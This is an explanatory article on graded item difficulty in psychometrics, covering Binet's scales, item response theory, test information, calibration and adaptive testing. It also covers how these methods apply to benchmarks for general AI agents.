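# Graded task difficulty in tests of general AI agents: what psychometrics offers and where it fails to transfer

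## What do psychologists mean by the difficulty of a test item?

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and other traits that cannot be observed directly. Its main instrument is the test, a set of questions or tasks called items, each scored separately. Test makers usually include items that range from easy to hard, because a test on which everyone succeeds, or everyone fails, does not show how test takers differ. People who evaluate general agents now face the same problem. These agents are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can pursue goals by taking actions over many kinds of task, such as repairing software or finding information on the web and filling in a form with it. Psychologists have worked on graded difficulty for more than a century, and AI evaluators have borrowed much of their vocabulary and mathematics.

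### From an order of tasks to a scale of ages

The practice developed in Paris, where in October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of children who could not follow ordinary lessons. The commission ruled that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but left others to decide what the examiners should ask. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon took on that task. Doctors at the time had no shared standard for diagnosis. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English edition of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) cite a child who came to an asylum colony with four medical certificates, each giving a different diagnosis.

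Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, set out a series of tests "of increasing difficulty", from the lowest level of intelligence that an examiner can observe up to the normal average. In the easiest test, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. A few tests later, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a similar-sized cube of white wood by sight, before putting either in the mouth. Binet tried every item on children in a Paris hospital and in primary schools, discarded many, and criticised colleagues who devised tests from theory alone. He wrote that the series ranks children, but that nobody can measure intellectual qualities the way one measures a surface.

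The 1905 items were ordered by difficulty but had no ages attached. In 1908 Binet and Simon placed each item at the age at which most children pass it, and they revised the scale in 1911. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), a translation of the 1911 version, places the repetition of two spoken digits at age three, three digits at four, five digits at eight and seven digits at fifteen. The 1908 version had placed five digits at age seven and seven digits at twelve. According to the translator's preface, Binet and Simon based the first placements on ten average pupils for each year of age from three to six and fifteen for each year from seven to twelve, so a single child could move a pass rate by seven to ten percentage points.

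The age scale measures both a task's difficulty and a child's mental level in years, so an examiner can compare the two directly. This feature outlasted the scale itself. But near a child's own level, success is a matter of probability. When Binet and Simon gave ten nine-year-olds the five tests for age nine, they counted 44 successes in 50 attempts; on the tests for age ten they counted 36. Different children failed different tests, and Binet and Simon concluded that no single ordering of the tests would have every child pass everything up to some point and fail everything after it.

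### The share who succeed

In classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the 1920s, the difficulty of an item is the share of a sample that solves it. If 90 of 100 pupils solve an item, its difficulty index is 0.9, so a higher index means an easier item. The index is easy to compute and describes a single group well.

An item's difficulty index depends on who takes the test because, as Baker (2001) points out in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, the same item can be easy for one group and hard for another. Binet and Simon found an example in 1908 when they cut a card along its diagonal and asked children to form a rectangle from the two triangles. A third of the four-year-olds succeeded, while hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so the index is about 0.33 for the younger group and about 0.92 for the older. Scores have a similar defect, because a pupil's percentage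 correct depends on which items the examiner chose. If one class averages 60% on one test and another class averages 70% on a different test, the percentages alone cannot show which class is stronger or which test is harder.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate these two influences by estimating ability and item properties together from a table of results. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, writes that many large-scale testing programmes use it to build and score their tests. The models start from a latent ability, which testers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers. Psychometricians write it θ (theta) and usually put zero in the middle of the scale, with most test takers between about −3 and +3. An item's difficulty, written b, is a point on the same scale, much as tasks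 and children in Paris were both given ages.

The simplest of these models comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in the 1960s. In the Rasch model the probability P that a test taker solves an item depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Baker works through an item with b = 1. For a test taker with θ = −1, the gap θ − b is −2, exp(2) is 7.389, and P is 1/8.389, or 0.12. At θ = 1, ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1, and P is exactly 0.5. At θ = 3, the gap is +2, exp(−2) is 0.135, and P is 1/1.135, or 0.88. The difficulty b is therefore defined as the ability at which a test taker succeeds half the time.

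The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal exp(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7, whatever the item. Because the odds depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, adding five to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. A value such as b = 1 therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the zero of the scale.

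A plot of P against ability gives the item characteristic curve, an S-shaped line that rises from near zero among weak test takers to near one among strong ones. A harder item has the same curve shifted to the right. The curve also shows how IRT avoids the flaw in the classical index. If every pupil in one class has θ = −1 and every pupil in another has θ = 3, about 12% of the first class and 88% of the second will solve Baker's item. The classical index therefore differs between the classes, but both results lie on the same curve, with b = 1. In practice nobody knows the pupils' abilities beforehand, so a computer has to estimate abilities and difficulties from the same answers, which is part of what test makers call calibration. Baker notes that IRT was impractical until computers became widely available.

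Real items differ in more than their location. Some separate test takers sharply: nearly everyone below a certain level fails and nearly everyone above it succeeds. On others the chance of success creeps up slowly. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination value, a, for this:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope of the curve at θ = b is a/4, so a larger a means a steeper curve. A negative a means that stronger test takers do worse on the item, which suggests that something is wrong with it.

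Guessing calls for one more term. On a multiple-choice question even a test taker who knows nothing will sometimes tick the right box, and the three-parameter model, which Birnbaum introduced in 1968, has a guessing floor, c, below which the chance of success never falls:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a floor, b is the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1, rather than the ability at which the odds are even. If c = 0.2, P at that ability is 0.6. The table applies all three formulas to items with difficulty b = 1.

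| Item, with b = 1 | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model (a = 1, c = 0) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter, shallow (a = 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Two-parameter, steep (a = 2) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Three-parameter (a = 1, c = 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

In the two middle rows, the steep item is much harder than the other for the weak test taker and easier for the strong one, although both items have the same b. So when slopes differ, which item is harder can depend on the test taker. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, where the curves never cross and the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. Some psychometricians prefer the Rasch model for this reason, even where a model with more parameters fits the answers better.

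These models assume that a single number, θ, captures everything about a test taker that affects success on the items, which psychometricians call unidimensionality. They also assume that answers are independent once ability is fixed. If a test taker has an even chance on each of two items, the chance of solving both must be a quarter, and solving one must not provide a hint for the other. The probability of success must also rise with ability on every item. The Rasch model adds two stricter conditions, that all items share one slope and that nobody succeeds by guessing. The number of items solved then contains all the information about ability in the answers, so two pupils who each solve 12 of the same 20 items get the same estimate, whichever 12 they solved. In the two-parameter model, success on an item with a steeper slope counts for more.

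### From pupils and questions to agents and tasks

The formulas don't require test takers to be human. They need only a table with test takers down the side, items across the top and a result in each cell, and AI evaluations produce such a table. *Data*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, calls it the response matrix and gives its size for dozens of tests. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to resolve real problems that programmers have reported in software projects, yields a table of 134 agents by 500 tasks. The table for WebArena, which tests agents on tasks they carry out on websites, is 14 by 812. An item may take an agent many steps, but the result is still a pass or a fail, or sometimes partial credit.

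A language model cannot browse a website by itself. It works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The harness contributes substantially to the result, so *Data* treats the combination of model and harness as the test taker in each row. An estimate of θ belongs to that combination, and the same model in another harness is, strictly, another test taker. P also has a more literal meaning for agents than for pupils, because an evaluator can start an agent from the same state ten times and count its successes. A child cannot forget a question and try it afresh, so for pupils P is in effect the share of children at a given ability who succeed.

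The classical index has the same flaw here. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows as new contest problems appear, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but about 11% of the model-problem pairs have no result because older models were tested only on the 713 or 880 problems that existed at the time. Newer models tend to be more capable, so a stronger group has attempted the latest problems, and a plain success rate will make those problems look easier than they are.

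Reading down a column of such a table, with the agents in order of ability, gives an item characteristic curve. Reading along a row, with the tasks in order of difficulty, gives its mirror image, the agent characteristic curve, which plots one agent's success rate against difficulty and falls as difficulty increases. Under the Rasch model, an agent with θ = 1 solves items of difficulty −1, 1 and 3 with probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and its ability is the difficulty at which its curve crosses one half. The model also implies that every agent's curve has the same steepness, but the curves of actual agents may differ. One agent might solve nearly everything up to some level and almost nothing beyond it, while another fails scattered easy tasks and solves scattered hard ones, and the two curves could still cross one half at the same point. An evaluator can also measure difficulty on the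 horizontal axis by expert ratings or the time that people need for each task, instead of an IRT estimate.

### Difficulty for whom?

If the IRT model holds, the value b does not shift when a sample contains more strong or more weak test takers, but it still depends on the kind of test taker and not on the task alone. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, observes that psychometricians generally derive difficulty from a population's results and have no theory of what makes the task hard. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is a very hard item on a scale built from human answers, but a pocket calculator multiplies them as easily as two times three. The human value of b therefore has no bearing on how hard the task is for the calculator.

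The alternative is to work out difficulty from the task itself, before anyone has attempted it. Researchers have tried using the number of elements a solver must keep in mind at once, or the size of a maze. Hernández-Orallo proposes looking at policies, which are rules that determine what an agent does next given what has happened so far. A task is easy if many simple policies do well on it, and a policy is simple if a short computer program can express it. This measure differs from how complicated the task looks. For example, an environment might emit an endless patternless string of zeros and ones and reward the agent for copying each symbol. Describing the string would take a great deal of space, but the winning policy is a single short instruction. In chess, by contrast, the rules fit on a page, but good play does not follow easily from them.

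A definition of this kind could in principle apply to children, calculators and agents alike, and to tasks that nobody has yet solved. In practice, researchers have to approximate the length of the shortest program, because no general procedure can compute it. They also have to show that the result predicts who succeeds before it can count as a measure of difficulty. A value of b is already tied to success because it is estimated from recorded successes and failures, though only for test takers like those who produced them.

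## Why does a test of general ability need both easy and hard tasks?

Item response theory puts ability and difficulty on one scale, but a test maker must still choose where on that scale the items lie. A wide range of difficulties lets the test measure both weak and strong test takers. But much of the test is then far too easy or far too hard for any given test taker, and those items add little to the measurement. The item characteristic curve determines how much precision is lost.

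### How much information one item gives

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell an agent with ability θ from one with slightly more. An item helps only if the abler agent succeeds on it noticeably more often. In the two-parameter model the slope of the curve at any point is aP(1 − P), where P is the chance of success there, so a small gain in ability raises P by that slope times the gain. Chance can hide the difference, because an agent with P = 0.7 still fails three times in ten. The variance of a pass-or-fail result, which measures this scatter, is P(1 − P). The item's information, I(θ), is the squared slope divided by the variance:

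I(θ) = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. Under the Rasch model, where a = 1, an item therefore gives the most information, 0.25 units, when ability equals difficulty. The information falls to 0.197 when the two are one unit apart, 0.105 at two units, 0.045 at three and 0.007 at five. An agent five units too strong for an item solves it more than 99% of the time, so the evaluator could have predicted the result without running the agent.

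The formula for an item's information includes the square of its discrimination, a. An item with a = 2 gives up to 1 unit of information, four times as much as a Rasch item, but when ability is two units from the item's difficulty, it gives only 0.07, less than a Rasch item of the same difficulty. An item with a = 0.5 never gives more than about 0.06, but at a distance of four units it gives more than either of the others. Hernández-Orallo (2016) writes in *AI Evaluation* that discrimination is not a global property, because a curve that is steep at one point is almost flat far from it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds the same trade-off when it fits a curve to each whole benchmark. Benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves separate models over a wider range.

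If answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information from different items simply adds up. The total determines the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate of ability and the true value:

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as much information.

### Two ways to arrange 25 items

Suppose a test maker has room for 25 Rasch items. The items could all have a difficulty of b = 0, which psychometricians call a peaked test, or they could be spaced evenly from b = −3 to b = 3, a quarter of a unit apart. For a test taker at θ = 0, each item of the peaked test gives 0.25 units of information, for a total of 6.25. The standard error is therefore 1/√6.25, or 0.40. The table below shows the results of the same calculation at other ability levels.

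| Ability θ | Standard error, all items at b = 0 | Standard error, items from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 1.37 |

The peaked test is better in the middle of the scale, where 15 items at b = 0 would measure a test taker at θ = 0 as precisely as all 25 items of the spread test. The two tests are equally precise at about θ = 1.75, where both have an error of 0.56, and the spread test is better beyond that point. The figures are the same at the corresponding negative abilities. A test maker using only items at b = 0 would need about 138 of them to measure a test taker at θ = 3 with an error of 0.40.

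Neither test measures ability well at θ = 5. An agent at that level solves even the hardest item in the spread test (b = 3) 88% of the time. A test with a wide spread of difficulties still covers a limited range, and the error in the ability estimate grows quickly outside it.

### Floor and ceiling

The ends of that range are the test's floor and ceiling. An agent at θ = 5 has about an 85% chance of solving every item in the peaked test and about a 55% chance in the spread test. After a perfect score, the standard error in the table understates the uncertainty. A perfect score becomes more likely as ability rises, so it sets no upper limit on the agent's ability. Failing every item likewise sets no lower limit. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes how bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, good and extremely good models both score 100%, and evaluators can compare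 models only while they are in between. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing, such as 25% with four options.

Scores near the ends of a test's range can look deceptively precise. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord (1952) imagined very weak examinees, five units below average, who nearly all score 0 or 1 and average 0.3. The usual measure of error is small because their scores barely vary. But examinees two units abler might average 0.31, so the test hardly separates the two groups. Lord therefore measured a test's discriminating power by dividing the slope of the average score by the scatter of scores. This ratio is the square root of the information defined above. Similarly, if an agent scores 100% on each of five runs, its score is perfectly repeatable but its ability remains almost unknown.

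A peaked test, whose items cluster around medium difficulty, measures ability less accurately far from the centre. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated such a test with 50 highly discriminating items. The standard error was about 0.12 at the centre and above 0.50 at an ability of θ = 1.8. When Weiss converted the number of correct answers into ability estimates, the estimates were too high by an average of 0.20 at θ = 1.2 and 0.50 at θ = 1.8. The simulated examinees at θ = 1.8 differed little in ability, but the standard deviation of their scores was almost six times that of their true abilities. According to Weiss, conventional test construction produces peaked tests because test makers keep the items that about half of a trial group solve and delete the very easy and very hard ones. This makes the test more reliable for the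 group as a whole, but it measures the people at the group's edges less accurately.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect for whole AI benchmarks. Its model converts a score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, into a value on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A score of 50% corresponds to an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176, give or take 4. The margin of 4 is rough and may well be too wide, because the model assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, whereas actual scores scatter less near 0% and 100%.

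### When a peaked test is better

Some psychometricians argued in the early 1950s that most tests should have a narrower range of difficulty. Lord (1951) wrote in *Considerations Regarding an Experimental Study of Peaked and Unpeaked Tests* that peaked tests, whose items are all similar in difficulty, were already widely accepted as best for dividing people into those who pass and those who fail. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord compared five hypothetical 100-item tests, one peaked and four with increasing spreads of difficulty. The peaked test discriminated better at every ability between −2.5 and +2.5. Since only about one examinee in a hundred falls outside those limits when abilities follow a normal distribution, Lord suggested that many existing tests would improve if their makers restricted the range of difficulty. Lord notes that Cronbach and Warrington reached similar conclusions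 for multiple-choice tests. These results were theoretical. Lord had considered an experiment on the overall reliability of the two kinds of test, but dropped the plan because even a careful design would probably have been inconclusive.

The advantage depends on how steep the items are. A shallow item gives some information over a wide range of ability, so a test maker can set all the items at one difficulty and still cover most people. In the 25-item example, the peaked test stays ahead up to θ = 1.75. Halving every slope would move that point to about 2.9, and doubling every slope would move it to about 1.2. Lord recognised this limit, but thought that the items in ordinary tests were not related closely enough to one another to require a spread of difficulties.

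A test with a pass mark should use items that test takers exactly at the mark solve half the time. The right difficulty depends on ability at that mark, not on the ability of the whole group. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, warns against the common mistake of selecting 30% of applicants with items that 30% of them solve. To award one scholarship among 100 candidates, a test maker would want items that the two best candidates solve about half the time, whether or not anyone else can solve them. Multiple-choice items should be somewhat easier than this rule implies, because guessing makes the results of hard items less reliable.

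AI evaluators sometimes need a peaked test. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards once an agent's ability to attack computer systems reaches θ = 2. With 25 Rasch items at b = 2, the standard error at that threshold is 0.40. A test with items spread from −3 to 3 would need about 52 items to be as precise there. Lord's warning applies here too. The company should not choose tasks because one in ten current agents can solve them, since that share changes with every new release while the threshold stays fixed. A peaked test also works well for comparing two agents already known to be close in ability.

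The company would learn much less about agents well below the threshold. At θ = −1 the error of its peaked test is 0.94, so two successive agents could differ by a whole unit without the evaluator detecting it. To measure how quickly its agents are approaching the threshold, the company also needs easier items.

### Why agents usually call for a wide range

Lord's argument for narrower tests relied on a population whose abilities are known to cluster around an average. Schoolchildren of one age are such a population, and next year's class will resemble this year's. AI agents have no comparable centre. An evaluator may have to compare a small model that runs on a phone with a leading company's largest model. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* covers about 200 models, and many of them would score at the floor or ceiling of a narrow test.

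Agents also improve between the design of a test and its use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, measured horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At that rate they roughly triple in six months. If an evaluator spends half a year building a test for today's agents, most of its items will be too easy by the time it is ready. Some items should therefore be too hard for every agent available when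 they are written. These items add almost no information at first, but they may later be the only ones that still separate the best agents.

A third reason is to track progress over several years. Suppose an evaluator builds one peaked test for the agents of 2024 and a much harder one for those of 2026. The older agents fail nearly everything on the second test, and the newer ones solve nearly everything on the first, so the evaluator cannot tell how far apart the two generations are. The evaluator can put the two tests on one scale only if some agents get informative results on both. A single test with a wide range of difficulty can measure both generations on the same scale.

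Most AI benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty, so Epoch AI combines their existing scores on a single scale. Its method estimates one capability value for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Models with scores on several benchmarks provide the links between them. The first version combined about 40 benchmarks. On its scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which is as large as the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In simulations, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number for each model is an oversimplification.

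Equal differences in score on a common scale may not reflect equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from 2026, argues that benchmark results can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small rise in score could reflect a very large gain in capability or hardly any. This objection applies at least as strongly to peaked tests, because their scores level off sooner at both low and high ability, but it does mean that a wide range of difficulty is not enough to settle whether AI progress is speeding up.

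A test that covers a wide range of difficulty doesn't have to give every item to every agent. Psychologists often use adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the answers so far, and Hernández-Orallo recommends giving an AI system tasks in the range of difficulty where its results will be informative. Both methods require a stock of items that already covers the whole range.

### How an average depends on the mix of difficulties

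Even with a wide range of items, an evaluator who reports only the average score discards much of the information. In this invented example, two agents attempted the same easy, medium and hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average, equal mix | Average, 60% easy, 20% medium, 20% hard | Average, 20% easy, 20% medium, 60% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
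| Agent A | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Agent B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 58% | 42% |

The agents tie at 50% on a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. Agent A's characteristic curve is much steeper than agent B's, perhaps because agent B's abilities are uneven. Agent A leads by 12 percentage points when most tasks are easy, and agent B leads by the same margin when most are hard, so the ranking depends entirely on the test maker's choice of tasks.

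How high an agent scores also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, as it does for pupils. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested how much this matters for language models, using results from 172 models on 22 sets of questions. They estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model. They then left out one language model, drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions from each set, and scored the model on each subset. The average scores were often far from the model's score on the full set, while the Rasch estimates, which take difficulty into account, covered the right value. This problem arises when evaluators cannot use the same questions for every model. For example, hospitals may be unable to share patient data, and people who test a model's security often adjust their attacks to each model.

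In another experiment, Truong and colleagues scored a model on 50 random questions and used the score to predict which of 50 others it would answer correctly. Predictions from the Rasch estimate scored 0.78 and those from the average score 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The average could only score 0.5, because it gives the same prediction for every question and so cannot rank them. The experiment with easy and hard subsets is therefore better evidence that averages mislead.

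An average does have a clear meaning when the mix of tasks matches the work to be done. A company that expects 60% of its tasks to be easy and 20% to be hard should choose agent A, which averages 70% in the table against the other agent's 58%. Hernández-Orallo defines average performance this way, weighting each problem by how likely it is to occur, but adds that drawing test problems in those proportions is usually not the best way to estimate it. The company could test both agents on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, report the three success rates separately, and weight them by its own workload. If its work becomes harder, it can change the weights without rerunning either agent.

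## How do test makers choose and calibrate items?

A test covers a range of ability only if its items are as easy or hard as their writers intended, and writers often guess wrong. Test makers therefore write more items than they need, try them on a sample of people and keep the ones that work.

### Writing and piloting items

Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, describe the usual order of work. Test makers define the ability they want to measure and choose a type of item, such as number series. Subject experts set out the mental steps that a solver should need, and item writers work to that specification. An independent panel then checks each item for factual errors and for unfairness to particular groups, and sends some back for revision, sometimes more than once. The items that pass go into a pilot. Large testing programmes often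 mix unscored new items into a live exam for this purpose. Reviewing the results can take several months or even a year, according to Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*

The pilot sample should resemble the people who will eventually take the test. When psychologists adapted the Wechsler intelligence scales for China, the hardest items proved only moderately hard, so the psychologists had to write harder ones. Sun, Liu and Luo (2019) had the same problem with number series, on which many Chinese students reached the ceiling of existing tests. In *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, they produced 92 new items and piloted them on 466 students from a vocational high school, an evening college and universities. A varied sample also makes the estimates more precise. The information formula applies to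 estimating items as well as people, so answers from people far above or below an item's level provide little information about its difficulty.

A computer then estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers. A simpler check of discrimination compares strong and weak test takers. Suppose 24 of the 30 people with the highest total scores solve an item, but only 9 of the 30 people with the lowest scores do. The success rates are 80% and 30%, so the item separates the two groups well. If the counts were 15 and 16, the test maker would discard the item. If the weak group did much better than the strong one, the test maker would look for an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key.

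Sun and colleagues dropped seven of their items, six of which more than 95% of students had solved. Dropping these easiest items did little harm here, because the aim was a hard test. The seventh, the series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, was supposed to require two steps of reasoning, but each number from the third on is just the sum of the two before it. All but three of the remaining items fitted the Rasch model acceptably. To check that the number series measured reasoning, Sun and colleagues also gave the students five figure puzzles from an established reasoning test. The two sets of results correlated at 0.70 after a correction for measurement error, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

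### Finding and filling gaps

Because ability and difficulty share a scale, a test maker can plot people and items along the same line. Psychometricians call this plot a person-item map, or Wright map. Here is an invented one for 40 people and eight Rasch items, with positions rounded to the nearest half unit.

| Position on the scale | People | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | H |
| 3.0 | 1 | G |
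| 2.5 | 2 | |
| 2.0 | 5 | |
| 1.5 | 6 | |
| 1.0 | 6 | |
| 0.5 | 7 | F |
| 0.0 | 6 | E |
| −0.5 | 4 | D |
| −1.0 | 2 | C |
| −1.5 | 1 | B |
| −2.0 | 0 | A |

Nineteen of the 40 people fall in the gap between items F and G. At θ = 1.75, in the middle of the gap, the eight items give 0.80 units of information, so the standard error is 1.12. At θ = −0.5, where items are plentiful, the standard error is 0.87. If the test maker adds four items at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the standard error falls to 0.76 at θ = 1.75 and to 0.77 at θ = −0.5.

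Test makers can also test for a gap statistically by dividing the difference between two neighbouring difficulties by the uncertainty of that difference. They treat a ratio above 1.96 as a real gap. For F and G the ratio is about 4.1. *Item-Level Analysis of a Newly Developed Interactive Nutrition Specific Physical Exam Competency*, which studied a tool for assessing physical examination skills, reported ratios from 0.42 to 11.8. But the ratio grows with sample size, so in a large pilot even a harmless gap will exceed 1.96. The standard error at that point on the scale is a better guide to whether the gap matters.

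A map can also reveal items whose measured difficulty doesn't match their intended level. *Rasch scaling procedures for informing development of a valid Fetal Surveillance Education* describes a test on monitoring babies' heartbeats before birth, whose makers had labelled each item with a level. One item from the lowest level proved harder than the expert committee had expected, and the analysts recommended a review to find out why.

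Once the calibrated items cover the line, the test maker can assemble a test. The test maker first decides how large an error is acceptable at each ability level. Dividing 1 by the square of each error gives the information the test needs at that level, and plotting these values gives the target information curve. For example, an error of 0.5 requires 4 units of information. The 12 items in the example supply about 1.7 units between θ = −0.5 and θ = 2, so reaching 4 units across that range would take about 29 items spread in the same way. A licensing exam would have a high target near the pass mark and a low one elsewhere. Software can search the stock of items, called the item bank, for a set that covers the required topics and whose information adds up to the target.

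### Putting different forms on one scale

Few people could answer every item in a large bank, and exams need new questions each year, so test makers give different groups different sets of items, called forms. They repeat some items, called anchor items, on more than one form. Because an anchor item's difficulty is the same for every group, test makers can use these items to tell whether a higher-scoring group is more able or just had an easier form.

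Suppose an analyst calibrates two forms separately, each time setting zero at the average ability of the group that took it. Three anchor items have difficulties of −0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 on form A, and −1.0, −0.4 and 0.2 on form B. They look easier on form B by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 units, so the form B group must be about 0.5 units more able on average. In a step called linking, the analyst adds 0.5 to every ability and difficulty from form B, which puts both forms on form A's scale.

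One bad anchor can distort the link between forms. If a fourth anchor looked 1.7 units easier on form B, perhaps because teachers had covered that question in class, the average shift would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The ability estimates of everyone who took form B would then be 0.3 units too high. Analysts therefore compare the anchors' shifts and remove any anchor whose shift differs markedly from the rest.

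Sun and colleagues used anchors to link four test forms. University students took the two harder forms, and the other students took the two easier ones. Each form shared 10 to 26 items with each of two others, so a single analysis could place all the items on one scale.

### Choosing items during the test

An examiner who gives an intelligence test to one person at a time can skip items that are obviously too easy or too hard. On many parts of the Wechsler scales, the items run from easy to hard, and the examiner starts at a point that depends on the person's age. If the person fails either of the first two items, the examiner works backwards until the person solves two in a row. The person then gets credit for all the easier items. The examiner stops after a set number of failures in a row, often three.

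Giving credit for easier items that were not asked is fairly safe, because under the Rasch model a person solves an item three units below their own level 95% of the time. Stopping after three straight failures is riskier, because someone with an even chance on each of three items will fail all three one time in eight and never get to try the later ones.

A computerised adaptive test replaces these rules with a calculation. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the person's ability and gives the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. It stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

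Suppose the bank has items with difficulties spaced 0.25 apart from −3 to 3, all with a discrimination of a = 2, and the program stops once the error is 0.45 or less. The program starts with a normal distribution of abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its first estimate is 0, with an error of 1. Without this starting distribution, a correct first answer would make the estimate infinite, because there would be no wrong answer yet to limit it.

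After each answer, the program looks for the value of θ at which

2 × (items solved − items that a person at θ would solve on average) = θ

The person solves the first item, which has difficulty b = 0. The new ability estimate is θ = 0.52, because the chance of solving the item at that ability is 0.74 and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52, where 2 is the items' discrimination. The unused item closest to this estimate has b = 0.5.

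| Item | Difficulty b | Result | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Solved | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Solved | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | Failed | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Solved | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.25 | Failed | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The program stops after five items. A fixed test of five equally discriminating items at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would leave an error of 0.58 for the same person, and it would need about 11 items spread the same way to match the adaptive test. An adaptive test needs a large bank because it uses up the items near its estimate. When the program chose the fifth item, it had already used the two closest to its estimate of 0.89, and the next closest was 0.36 units away.

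In this design every test taker starts with the same item, which would soon become widely known. Sommer and Arendasy cite many studies in which items became easier and separated people less well after test takers passed them on to others. Exposure control limits how often each item appears. One method is to pick at random among the five most informative items, which in this bank would lose about a tenth of the information. The Sympson-Hetter method assigns each item a probability of being shown when the program selects it. Test makers set these probabilities in simulations so that no item reaches more than, say, 20% of test takers. A testing programme can also rotate several item banks.

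Adaptive tests withstand leaks better than fixed ones, but they need far more items. Sommer and Arendasy note that adaptive testing has saved less money than its supporters expected, and that researchers often blame the cost of writing items.

### Generating items from templates

Automatic item generation reduces this cost by using a computer to fill in templates. Some features of a template, which psychometricians call radicals, are meant to change an item's difficulty. Others, called incidentals, are meant to change only its appearance. In a number series, the rule that connects the numbers is a radical and the starting number is an incidental. Sun and colleagues kept starting numbers, increments and ratios at 5 or below so that awkward arithmetic would not make some items harder than others.

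Their generator has 18 templates. They predicted each item's difficulty with the linear logistic test model, a version of the Rasch model in which b is a sum of contributions from the item's features. The baseline is a series of whole numbers that grows by a constant amount. Making each number the sum of the previous two adds 1.77 units. Applying that rule to the increments between the numbers, so that the solver needs two steps, adds another 3.81, for a total of 5.58. Features can also interact. Using fractions adds 3.15 units to the baseline series, but less to a series in which each number is a fixed multiple of the last, because fractions are easier to multiply than to add. The table compares some of the predictions with difficulties estimated from students' answers. Both columns show difficulty relative to the easiest template.

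| Example series | Rule | Predicted from features | Estimated from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | Add a constant | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 6, 9, 15 | Add the previous two numbers | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2, 5/2 | Add a constant, with fractions | 3.15 | 3.57 |
| 3, 4, 6, 9, 14 | Each increment is the sum of the previous two | 5.58 | 4.99 |
| 1, 2, 4, 16, 128 | Each ratio is the product of the previous two | 6.38 | 6.15 |

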